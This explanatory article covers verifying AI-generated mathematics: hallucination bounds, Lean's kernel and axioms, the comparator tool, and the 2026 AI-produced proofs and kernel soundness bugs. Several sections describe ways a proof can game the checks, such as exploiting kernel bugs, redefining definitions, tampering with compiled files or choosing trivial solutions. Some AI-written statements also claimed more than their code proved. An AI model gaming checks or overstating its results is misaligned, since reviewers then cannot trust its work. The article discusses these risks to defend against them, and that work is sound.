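# Checking AI-generated proofs, computations and scientific results when errors cannot be eliminated

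## What has to be checked in an AI-generated result, and why can errors not be ruled out?

Verifying an AI-generated result means finding out whether a proof, computation or scientific conclusion is correct, and under which conditions. People have mostly checked such work by reading it, but they can no longer read fast enough to keep up. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, the chemists Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) argue that AI-assisted research is now limited by the effort of re-checking results rather than the ability to generate them. Readers can't tell right answers from wrong ones by tone, because both come in the same confident prose.

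### Three kinds of result

A proof is a chain of reasoning from axioms and earlier theorems to a new theorem. A computation here means a program's output, such as a number, a table of orbits, or a simulated flow of air over a wing. An empirical conclusion is a claim about the world inferred from data, such as the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure.

| | Does the conclusion follow from its premises? | Does it express the intended claim? | Does it hold in the world, or matter? |
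|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Each step has to follow from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems | The theorem has to be the one that the mathematician asked about | The theorem has to be worth having |
| Computation | The program has to carry out its method without bugs, and rounding errors have to stay small | The program has to solve the intended problem, in the intended units | The equations have to describe the real system closely enough |
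| Empirical conclusion | The inference has to follow from the data and the stated assumptions | The measured quantity has to be the one in the question | The assumptions have to be true, and the conclusion has to carry over to new cases |

Medvedev and colleagues give an example in which the inference is easy but choosing the assumptions is not. Someone draws ten balls from a box of 50, and all ten are black. Across similar boxes, the fraction of black balls averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. How likely is it that the next ball is black? A short derivation with Bayes' rule looks convincing but omits the shape of the distribution over possible boxes and whether drawn balls are put back. These choices change the answer. If the number of black balls follows a beta-binomial distribution (a standard choice for counts like this) and drawn balls stay out, the probability is about 82%.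 If the black fraction follows a continuous beta distribution and each ball is put back before the next draw, it is about 84%. Both derivations are valid, and checking the algebra will not show which one fits the box.

The same difficulty affects empirical science. A theory usually predicts the observations, and scientists then reason backwards from the observations to the theory. However much data there is, that backward step is a deduction only if assumptions are added, such as a probability model, and a person has to decide whether to accept them.

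A proof has to be judged on its value as well as its correctness. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that a journal judges both whether a paper's mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. Software can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but it can't determine whether that result is interesting.

### Formal proofs and the software that checks them

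In a human proof, the author deliberately leaves out steps that an expert can fill in, because a proof with every step written out would be too long to read. A formal proof has no such gaps, and its author writes it in a fully precise language so that a program can check every step. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

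*Mutating Lean proofs looking for issues*, a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, includes a short proof that shows how Lean proofs are written. A sequence starts 7, 4, 9 and repeats every three terms. The theorem is that the terms at positions 2019 and 2020, counting from zero, add up to 11. A person would notice that 2019 is a multiple of three and stop there. The Lean proof takes about twenty lines. It first proves by induction that, for every whole number k, position 3k has the same value as position 0 and position 3k + 1 has the same value as position 1. It then establishes that 2019 = 3 × 673 and 2020 = 3 × 673 + 1, and finally substitutes 7 and 4. Lean accepts the proof even though it never uses the premise that the third term is 9.

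A proof assistant's kernel is a small program that decides whether to accept a proof by applying only the rules of the logic. If the kernel is sound and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its premises. Most Lean proofs also use Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts review. A proof can use a Mathlib theorem without proving it again.

Formal proofs used to be rare because people had to write them by hand. AI systems have made them more common through autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into formal statements and proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the blog Xena, reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Anthropic sent him a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

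Formal proofs are attractive because they let a reader accept the reasoning without knowing where it came from. No researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, a problem the Simons Foundation calls a "trust bottleneck". Mathematicians have therefore relied on authors they know and journals they trust. An AI system that releases hundreds of papers at once has no comparable track record for judging each paper.

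### How small errors add up

Suppose that each step of an argument has a 1% chance of being wrong and that errors are independent. The chance that all 200 steps of an argument are correct is then 0.99^200, or about 13%, and an argument of this length has two wrong steps on average. The error rate per step would have to fall to about one in 1,900 for the chance of a flawless argument to reach 90%. A review that catches and fixes nine in ten errors raises the chance from 13% to about 82%, which still leaves a flaw in nearly one argument in five.

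Real errors are not independent, because a system that misunderstands a definition will tend to misuse it wherever it comes up. Errors therefore cluster in some arguments and are absent from others, which makes flawless arguments more common than 13% at the same average error rate per step. Many wrong steps can also be repaired, so the chance that the theorem is true may be much higher than 13%, which is the chance that the argument contains no error.

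The same multiplication applies to a batch of papers. If each of 722 papers had a 99% chance of being right, and errors were again independent, about seven would be wrong on average, and the chance that all of them were right would be below one in a thousand. A producer that is very reliable on each paper can therefore still be almost certain to publish at least one that is wrong.

### Limits on error-free generation

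Better training may not eliminate errors from the generating system. Most of these results come from language models, which are probability distributions over text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied how often such a model should produce false statements about arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from a rule, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. They assumed that the training data contains no false statements and that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text. Under these conditions, the model's rate of false statements is at least close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

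Alan Turing showed that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much of the whole distribution the sample missed. A calibrated model has to give that missing part the right probability, but its training data doesn't show which unseen statements are true. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

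Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to errors of every kind. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now set a test in which half the items come from the training data, all of them valid, and half come at random from E, and ask for each item whether it is valid. Any language model supplies a crude way to take this test: accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise reject it. Write err_test for the share of items that this method gets wrong, and err for the rate at which the model itself generates errors. Then

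err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration: the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and the total probability that the training data gives them.

To prove this, suppose the method wrongly accepts a tenth of the texts in E. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so they take up more than a tenth of its output. Suppose also that the method wrongly rejects valid texts that make up a tenth of the training data. A well-calibrated model then places about a tenth of its output on rejected texts. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors. These errors are separate from the wrongly accepted ones, so the two shares add up. The factor of two appears because valid texts and errors each make up half the test. For birthdays,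 |V|/|E| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

The bound applies to base models, which have learned only to predict text, and later training usually makes a model less calibrated, so the bound does not predict how often a system of 2026 will write a bad proof. Mathematical truth also follows rules, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err on systematic facts such as arithmetic. The link between judging and generating still applies to proofs, so if a calibrated model cannot tell valid arguments from invalid ones, some of its output will be invalid. Sometimes the cause is just a poor model. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out as it reasons, counts letters reliably. Other questions are computationally hard, such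 as decrypting a message without the key, and even a far more capable system would have to guess or decline to answer them.

Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that any model that assigns probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce some false ones. Their result assumes that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The focus on statements outside the training data fits research well, since new mathematics is outside it by definition. The assumption of equal likelihood fits badly, because reasoning can tell true unseen statements from false ones, and a proof check can do so very sharply. The theorem is best read as describing a generator that has nothing to check its output against.

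A system can also avoid errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe one with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else and so never errs. They conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models. Medvedev and colleagues cite Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem for the view that hallucinations are unavoidable, but the theorem doesn't show this, and Kalai and Vempala themselves warn against that reading. Because a system that always abstains is perfectly reliable but useless, *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) focuses on how large a class of inputs an error-free system can answer. Nobody has a good estimate of this for open research problems.

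Most tests of language models encourage guessing, because they award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is higher than the zero for abstaining only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, for example, each wrong answer loses nine points.

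A separate group of impossibility results comes from the theory of computation. They show that every model must fail on some inputs, using arguments similar to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts these results but argues that such inputs may be so rare that users hardly ever encounter them. That is a fair reply to the claim that AI output can never be reliable, though it can't assure a mathematician that the particular proof they want to build on is correct.

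### Errors in human proofs

Human mathematics also contains errors. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a serious gap, which he later repaired with Richard Taylor. The blog Shape of Code cites a sample of 51 reviews of published proofs in which about a third of the proofs had serious errors that were hard to correct. That figure is not an error rate for mathematics as a whole, because papers that attract a critical review are not a random sample. An earlier post on the blog describes an unsuccessful search for systematic data. Many published mistakes can be fixed so that the theorem still holds, but journals are not always willing to print the correction.

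Even papers about error can contain mistakes. Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a threshold t as t/(1 − t), but list it as 2 for a threshold of 0.75, where the formula gives 3. Their argument doesn't depend on this value, and most readers will have missed the mistake.

Errors in human proofs usually come to light when other mathematicians use an important theorem, teach it and try to extend it. A complicated proof of a minor result may never get a second careful reader. AI systems add many more proofs that may go unchecked, fluently written and presented as complete. When OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, it conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such specialised areas is hard to establish without expert review. In *FrontierMath*, the research group Epoch AI says that evaluating mathematics papers is laborious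 and error-prone even for humans, so it picks open problems whose solutions a program can verify.

### The OpenAI release of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model in a public repository, with results on 372 mathematical problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. The repository has rules for revising and citing the papers. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company drew on advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Xena reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

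Less than a day later, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. A wrong sign is easy to overlook and can make a result wrong by any amount. For example, two equal terms that should cancel to zero may be added together instead.

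OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that the revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated one citation. A company spokesperson welcomed scrutiny and described the release as an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts. A campaign group of professional mathematicians called the mass release a show of power, complained that nobody in the field had asked for the work, and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Fields Medalist Terence Tao reposted the group's statement.

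Three withdrawals out of 722 papers put the rate of fatal errors at 0.4% or higher. That figure looks very good beside the record of human proofs, but it includes only the errors that somebody found within a day. No one could have read the whole collection in that time, and more than half of the papers had no formal proof to narrow the search.

The way the error spread matters more than the rate. One mistake removed three papers, because two of them depended on the third. A reader who checked only the reasoning inside a dependent paper could have found no error and still accepted an unproved conclusion. If a paper uses five earlier results, and each of those results and the paper's own argument has an independent 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all six are sound is about 94%. That chance falls further if the earlier results have dependencies of their own. Failures also come in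 clusters, because a faulty result removes support from everything built on it.

When a proof fails, the effect on later papers depends on what they used from it. If they needed only the theorem, any new proof of it restores them unchanged. If they used a particular construction, as the two dependent manuscripts did, a different proof may not supply it, and someone has to check again that the later arguments work. In the meantime, the reasoning in a dependent paper can still support the weaker claim that its conclusion holds if the missing result does.

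Withdrawing a proof does not show that its theorem is false. Only a counterexample or a proof of the opposite could show that. *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, one of the three withdrawn manuscripts, concerns a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous question in geometry. Its withdrawal leaves open whether those classes are algebraic, but the claim is no longer proved by this argument, and anyone who had cited it needed to know. The revisions that only spelled out assumptions and dependencies were therefore worth making, because without a record of which papers depend on which, nobody can tell which results the next sign error affects.

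## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

A formal proof refers by name to every earlier theorem it uses, so a program can trace its dependencies back to the axioms. If the axioms hold and the checking software works correctly, the formal statement is true. This settles a mathematician's question only if the formal statement means what the mathematician intended and somebody has run the checks properly.

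### How the kernel checks a proof

In Lean, every expression is called a term and has a type. The term 3 has the type ℕ, the natural numbers, and a doubling function has the type ℕ → ℕ because it takes and returns a natural number. Lean also treats each proposition as a type, whose terms are the proofs of that proposition. Proving a theorem therefore means constructing a term of the type that states it. This is possible for 2 + 2 = 4 but not for 2 + 2 = 5, which has no terms.

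The proposition "A implies B" is the type A → B, whose terms are functions that turn any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose that a is a proof of A and f is a proof of "A implies B". Applying f to a then gives a proof of B:

```
theorem b_holds (A B : Prop) (a : A) (f : A → B) : B := f a
```

The brackets contain the premises, the B after them is the statement, and `f a` is the proof. To check it, the kernel looks up the types of f and a, which are A → B and A. Since f takes a proof of A and a is a proof of A, `f a` has type B. This matches the stated type, so the kernel accepts the proof. If a were a proof of some other proposition C, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the term. Similarly, a proof of a statement about all numbers is a function that takes any number n and returns a proof of the statement for that n.

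Comparing types can involve calculation. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k, so a proof that 3 is odd consists of a value for k and a proof of the equation. The value 1 works. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) deliberately supplies 2 instead, which requires a proof that 3 = 5, and Lean rejects the proof. A sign error fails for the same reason, because the author has proved a different equation from the one the next step requires.

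Most people use tactics, which are programs that build a term step by step, rather than writing the term by hand. AI systems do the same. A tactic may contain bugs or use any amount of guesswork, but the kernel still checks the term it produces.

Lean's foundations are close in strength to the ones that mathematicians already rely on. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ZFC, the standard set theory, into the kind of type theory that Lean uses. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into ZFC, with added assumptions about very large infinite sets.

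### Axioms and "sorry"

An axiom in Lean is a term that an author declares instead of constructing. The kernel allows any such declaration, including a false one. Anyone can write

```
axiom shortcut : 1 = 2
```

and then prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, since everything follows from a falsehood. The kernel makes no mistake when it accepts this proof, because the theorem does follow from the axiom. A reader therefore needs to know which axioms a proof uses. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists them for the theorem and everything it depends on.

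Three axioms are standard in Lean, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes them as benign:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, so that a proof can replace one with the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same object. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 13 are the same hour, and the axiom makes them equal in the type of clock hours.
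- `Classical.choice` provides an element of any type that is not empty, without a method for finding one. With the other two axioms it yields the law of excluded middle, by which every proposition is either true or false.

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Authors use it to lay out a long argument before they fill in the details. Lean gives a warning and continues, treating the gap as an axiom named `sorryAx`. The editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem whose own proof is complete, even if a lemma it relies on still contains a `sorry`. The axiom listing for that theorem includes `sorryAx`, even when the theorem depends on the gap only indirectly.

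An extra axiom can be legitimate. Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's online chat, could imagine a proof that uses one to assume an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize. The theorem is then conditional on that result, which a reader has to judge by other means. Rute estimates that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

In Lean versions up to 4.28, the listing could also include `Lean.trustCompiler`, which marks a proof that relies on the output of compiled code. The kernel doesn't repeat the compiled code's calculation, so the compiler becomes part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a check to mean what it seems to mean.

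An axiom listing holds for one version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives the example of a one-line theorem about even remainders. Its listing gained `Classical.choice` between Lean 4.35.0 and 4.36.0, although the theorem had not changed, because the new version used a different library proof of a routine fact, and that proof depends on the axiom.

### Buzzard's four questions

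In November 2026, with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts as his main example, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions on Xena for anyone judging a repository of Lean code, particularly one that an AI system wrote:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that very statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

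He noted that nobody had yet answered all four for many of the OpenAI papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

Matching the statement to the claim takes a reader who knows both Lean and the mathematics. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. It looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would soon come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement weaker is more dangerous, since a valid proof of the weaker theorem passes every other check. (A later section covers ways to test a formal statement.)

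Sometimes the code proves a different result from the one in the title. One of OpenAI's papers claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers that corollary impressive in itself, and OpenAI had never said that the code covered the whole conjecture. Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, reported a similar problem after using Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

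### Compiling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Compiling a Lean project runs its tactics, builds the proof terms and passes them to the kernel. An ordinary computer can do this for a typical project, but Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, released in September 2026, needed much more. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

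Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code before the announcement. He put it in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer, because Lean code can run arbitrary commands during compilation and could in principle delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He reports in Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that compiling the proof on that machine took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. The proof then passed the checking tool comparator.

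Few mathematicians could have repeated this check, and Buzzard needed the producer's hardware to test its claim. The code is public, so anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check.

The proof's main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. An earlier formalization by other mathematicians covers the "regular" odd primes, which include all the odd primes below 37. A human referee might overlook a gap between two such results, but the kernel accepts the theorem only if the cases together cover every exponent.

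The kernel guarantees the final theorem, but not that its proof matches the published literature. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used pairs of AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers behind it. One agent looked for differences, and the other challenged its report. Some intermediate results were narrower than the published ones. The code also defines a "modular" elliptic curve, a central notion in the proof, by matching two lists of coefficients, while the source paper uses geometric properties. The audit found no formal theorem connecting the two definitions. These differences don't weaken Fermat's Last Theorem, whose formal statement involves only whole numbers and correctly requires a, b and c to be positive. But anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate theorem has to read its statement first rather than rely on its name.

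### How comparator separates the statement from the proof

A successful compilation shows that Lean accepted some theorem, but it may not be the one the file appears to state. Lean lets users define new notation and write programs that extend the language, so a file could change the meaning of a familiar symbol and then state a theorem that only looks like a famous one. Its code could also insert a theorem into Lean's records without having the kernel check it.

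The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user or exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a precaution for checking them and implies nothing about the system's intentions, since a system that searches for anything that passes a test may find a fault in the test.

For such proofs the manual recommends comparator. A person who wants a theorem proved writes a short file, the challenge, with the exact statement and a `sorry` in place of the proof. The other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a full proof. The tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, describes the steps:

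1. Comparator compiles the challenge and the solution separately, each in a sandbox.
2. It exports both results to plain data that contains the definitions, statements and proof terms but no programs to run.
3. It checks that every definition behind the challenge's statement is identical in the solution, down to Lean's most basic ones. If the solution has redefined "prime number", for example, the comparison fails even though the text of the theorem is the same.
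4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
5. It sends the exported solution through the kernel again.

The sandbox protects the evidence as well as the user's files. If a solution could write freely to the disk while compiling, it might alter the challenge, and comparator would then confirm a match with the wrong statement. For the same reason, the check is reliable only if the user has not already compiled the solution on that machine without a sandbox.

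If all the steps succeed, the solution proves the challenge's statement from the permitted axioms, provided that the challenge is right, the sandbox works and the kernel is correct. To reduce dependence on a single kernel, comparator can also run independently written ones. The next section covers their strengths and failures. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Buzzard names comparator and its `--paranoid` mode, which runs all the available kernels, as the tools for his last two questions.

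Comparator's automatic checks are not enough when a challenge leaves something for the solver to define. Suppose a challenge asks for a proposition P and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to P. The person who sets it hopes the solver will settle the question by choosing "true" or "false" as P. But the solver can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. This proof passes every automatic check, so the documentation requires a further reviewer, possibly a human, for challenges of this type.

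### The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers.

The release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and a four-page note. There was no paper for a referee to read. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026) reports that a draft in ordinary prose had exceeded 250,000 pages and that Alpöge himself had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The case for the proof therefore rested entirely on the Lean code.

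The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through Buzzard's four questions and certified both the statement and the proof. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, endorsed the certification.

Checking the statement was unusually easy, because Mathlib already contained one that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean functions need a value everywhere. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that Mathlib's version has an arbitrary value of about −0.977 there. Since this is not zero, excluding 1 makes no difference to the theorem.

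For compilation, the communities counted dozens of people who had built the whole library and obtained the same exported proof. The most detailed public record comes from Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a page by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland. It gives these results as of 22:05 UTC on the day of the release:

| Check | What a pass rules out | Result |
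|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | Missing files and broken proofs | No errors |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Altered library definitions | All 8,322 identical |
| List the axioms | Gaps and hidden assumptions | Only the three standard axioms |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | Theorems that never reached the kernel | All accepted |
| Run the independent kernel nanoda on the exported proof | A proof that depends on a fault in Lean's own kernel | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
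| Run the independent checker con-leche on the exported proof | The same | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Run the independent checker lean4lean on every module | The same | All accepted, five of them only after an increase in the step limit |
| Match the theorems to the challenge with con-leche | A proof of some other statement | All match |
| Run Lean's own kernels on the exported proof | Tampering with the compiled files | Still running |
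| Run comparator from start to finish | Several of the above in one procedure | Statements and axioms passed, kernels still running |

The challenge was a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche found that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with a formal proof that, assuming standard set theory, they cannot accept a false theorem. The versions included with Lean at the time neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions. A newer version of con-leche accepted it.

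Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also used it to repeat the main checks at the University of Waterloo. An AI system from the company behind the proof therefore helped to verify it, but this matters little because the verdicts came from ordinary checking programs that anyone can run. Sutherland published the 62-gigabyte exported proof with its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file does. A reader with about 50 gigabytes of memory and enough processors can check that file in minutes without compiling the original code.

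The joint statement of November 21 lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, but Maier describes that run as unfinished on the morning of November 22, along with the kernel stage of the comparator run. Sutherland's record suggests a possible explanation: the official kernel had accepted every compiled module on the first day, while its slower pass over the exported proof was still running. Checking the export gives stronger evidence, because malicious code could in principle tamper with compiled files. Still, nanoda and con-leche had both accepted the export by then, so a false theorem would have had to get past two separately written programs.

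The first builds also did not rule out that the code had interfered with its own compilation. By November 22, volunteers had recompiled everything in a sandbox without network access and obtained an identical exported proof.

The certification covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's release contains four more theorems. One restates the hypothesis, and three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The software checks covered all five theorems, but the formal statements of the extra four came with the release and had no history of expert review in Mathlib. Readers have to judge them directly, which is feasible because all the statements total about twenty lines. Rubinstein published an explanation of why they express the intended claims. Mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis"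 for much broader families of functions, which the release does not cover.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. This proof was short enough for the full comparator run to finish. Rubinstein reports that the run took five hours and that all six kernels accepted the proof. He couldn't use the sandbox on his computing cluster, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. However, the shorter proof uses a different version of Mathlib. The main definitions read the same in both versions, but some of the definitions they depend on differ. Sutherland had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

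## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. The most serious are soundness bugs, which let the checker accept a proof of something false. These used to be rare in Lean. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2026) notes that nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, in its entire release history. In the summer of 2026, however, people using AI models found several in the current kernel within weeks. One of them let the kernel accept a false disproof of a famous conjecture.

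### What the trusted base contains

When a kernel accepts a proof, the verdict is reliable only if four things are in order:

- **The logic.** The rules must not allow anyone to derive a contradiction.
- **The kernel's code.** It must apply those rules and no others.
- **The compiler and runtime.** The compiler turns the kernel's source code into machine instructions. The runtime manages memory and handles very large numbers while the kernel runs.
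- **The hardware.** The processor and memory must work correctly. A stray memory error is unlikely to recur on another machine, so repeating the check elsewhere is a good safeguard.

A flaw in the logic would be far worse than a programming mistake. Every checker that followed the same rules would have the flaw, and mathematicians would have to change the rules and re-examine old proofs. A programming mistake affects one checker and any others that copied its code, and someone can fix it and run the old proofs again.

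The logic is also the best-supported part. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) tighten the known link between Lean's type theory and standard set theory. They prove that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in standard set theory with an added assumption. The assumption is that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", sizes of infinite set so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist.

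A theorem about a logic on paper may not cover everything in the software that implements it. An earlier version of *Lean4Lean* (2024) warned that Lean 4 had added features that an older soundness proof did not directly cover, including nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a natural number. An inductive type is nested if its definition uses the type itself inside another type, as when a tree is defined as a label and a list of smaller trees.

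Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, thinks people exaggerated the danger in the theory of these types. The kernel translates them into a simpler kind of inductive type, and Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that this idea always seemed plausible to him. He expected mistakes in the code instead, because the translation needs complicated bookkeeping, and the most prominent bug of 2026 was in that code.

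### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found a counterexample.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a short proof of `False`, the proposition that should have no proof and from which every other proposition follows. The Lean developers had a fix ready within an hour of that report.

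According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), two unrelated bugs let the disproof pass both checkers. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain nested inductive types. The old version of nanoda checked that part but omitted a different check. The disproof placed an invalid expression in the part Lean's kernel skipped, and used one that the old nanoda would accept. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

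A mathematician would have been very unlikely to trigger the kernel bug by accident, because Lean's ordinary front end, which translates what an author types into terms, rejects the invalid expression. To get past the front end, a file has to contain a program that sends the definition directly to the kernel. But the precautions against dishonest files did not stop the bug. According to the notice in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, it worked even with comparator, the tool that separates the statement from the proof.

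Some people proposed removing or restricting such programs. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write the compiled files directly or modify the computer's memory. The kernel must reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

### Other faults found in 2026

A few days before the Collatz bug was found, Patrick Hulin found another soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* says this bug did not affect comparator, because the exploit had to run in the same process as the kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel and found more mistakes. People working with AI also found seven kernel bugs in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq.

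The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve kernel changes. It describes five as fixes for soundness problems and one as a fix for a possible problem. Two of the five soundness problems could affect people who used comparator without an independent checker. *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* added two more soundness fixes and repairs outside the kernel's logic.

| Fault | Part of the trusted base | Result with other checkers |
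|---|---|---|
| Missing check behind the Collatz disproof | Kernel code | An outdated nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean had the same bug |
| Mistakes that Selsam found in July | Kernel code | Nanoda caught all of them |
| Faulty storage of earlier comparisons | Kernel code | Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| Faulty test of whether a term is a proposition | Kernel code | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably does not have the bug |
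| Overflow in a memory counter | Runtime | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected |
| Errors in old versions of GMP, a library for large numbers | Runtime | Checkers that don't use GMP were unaffected |

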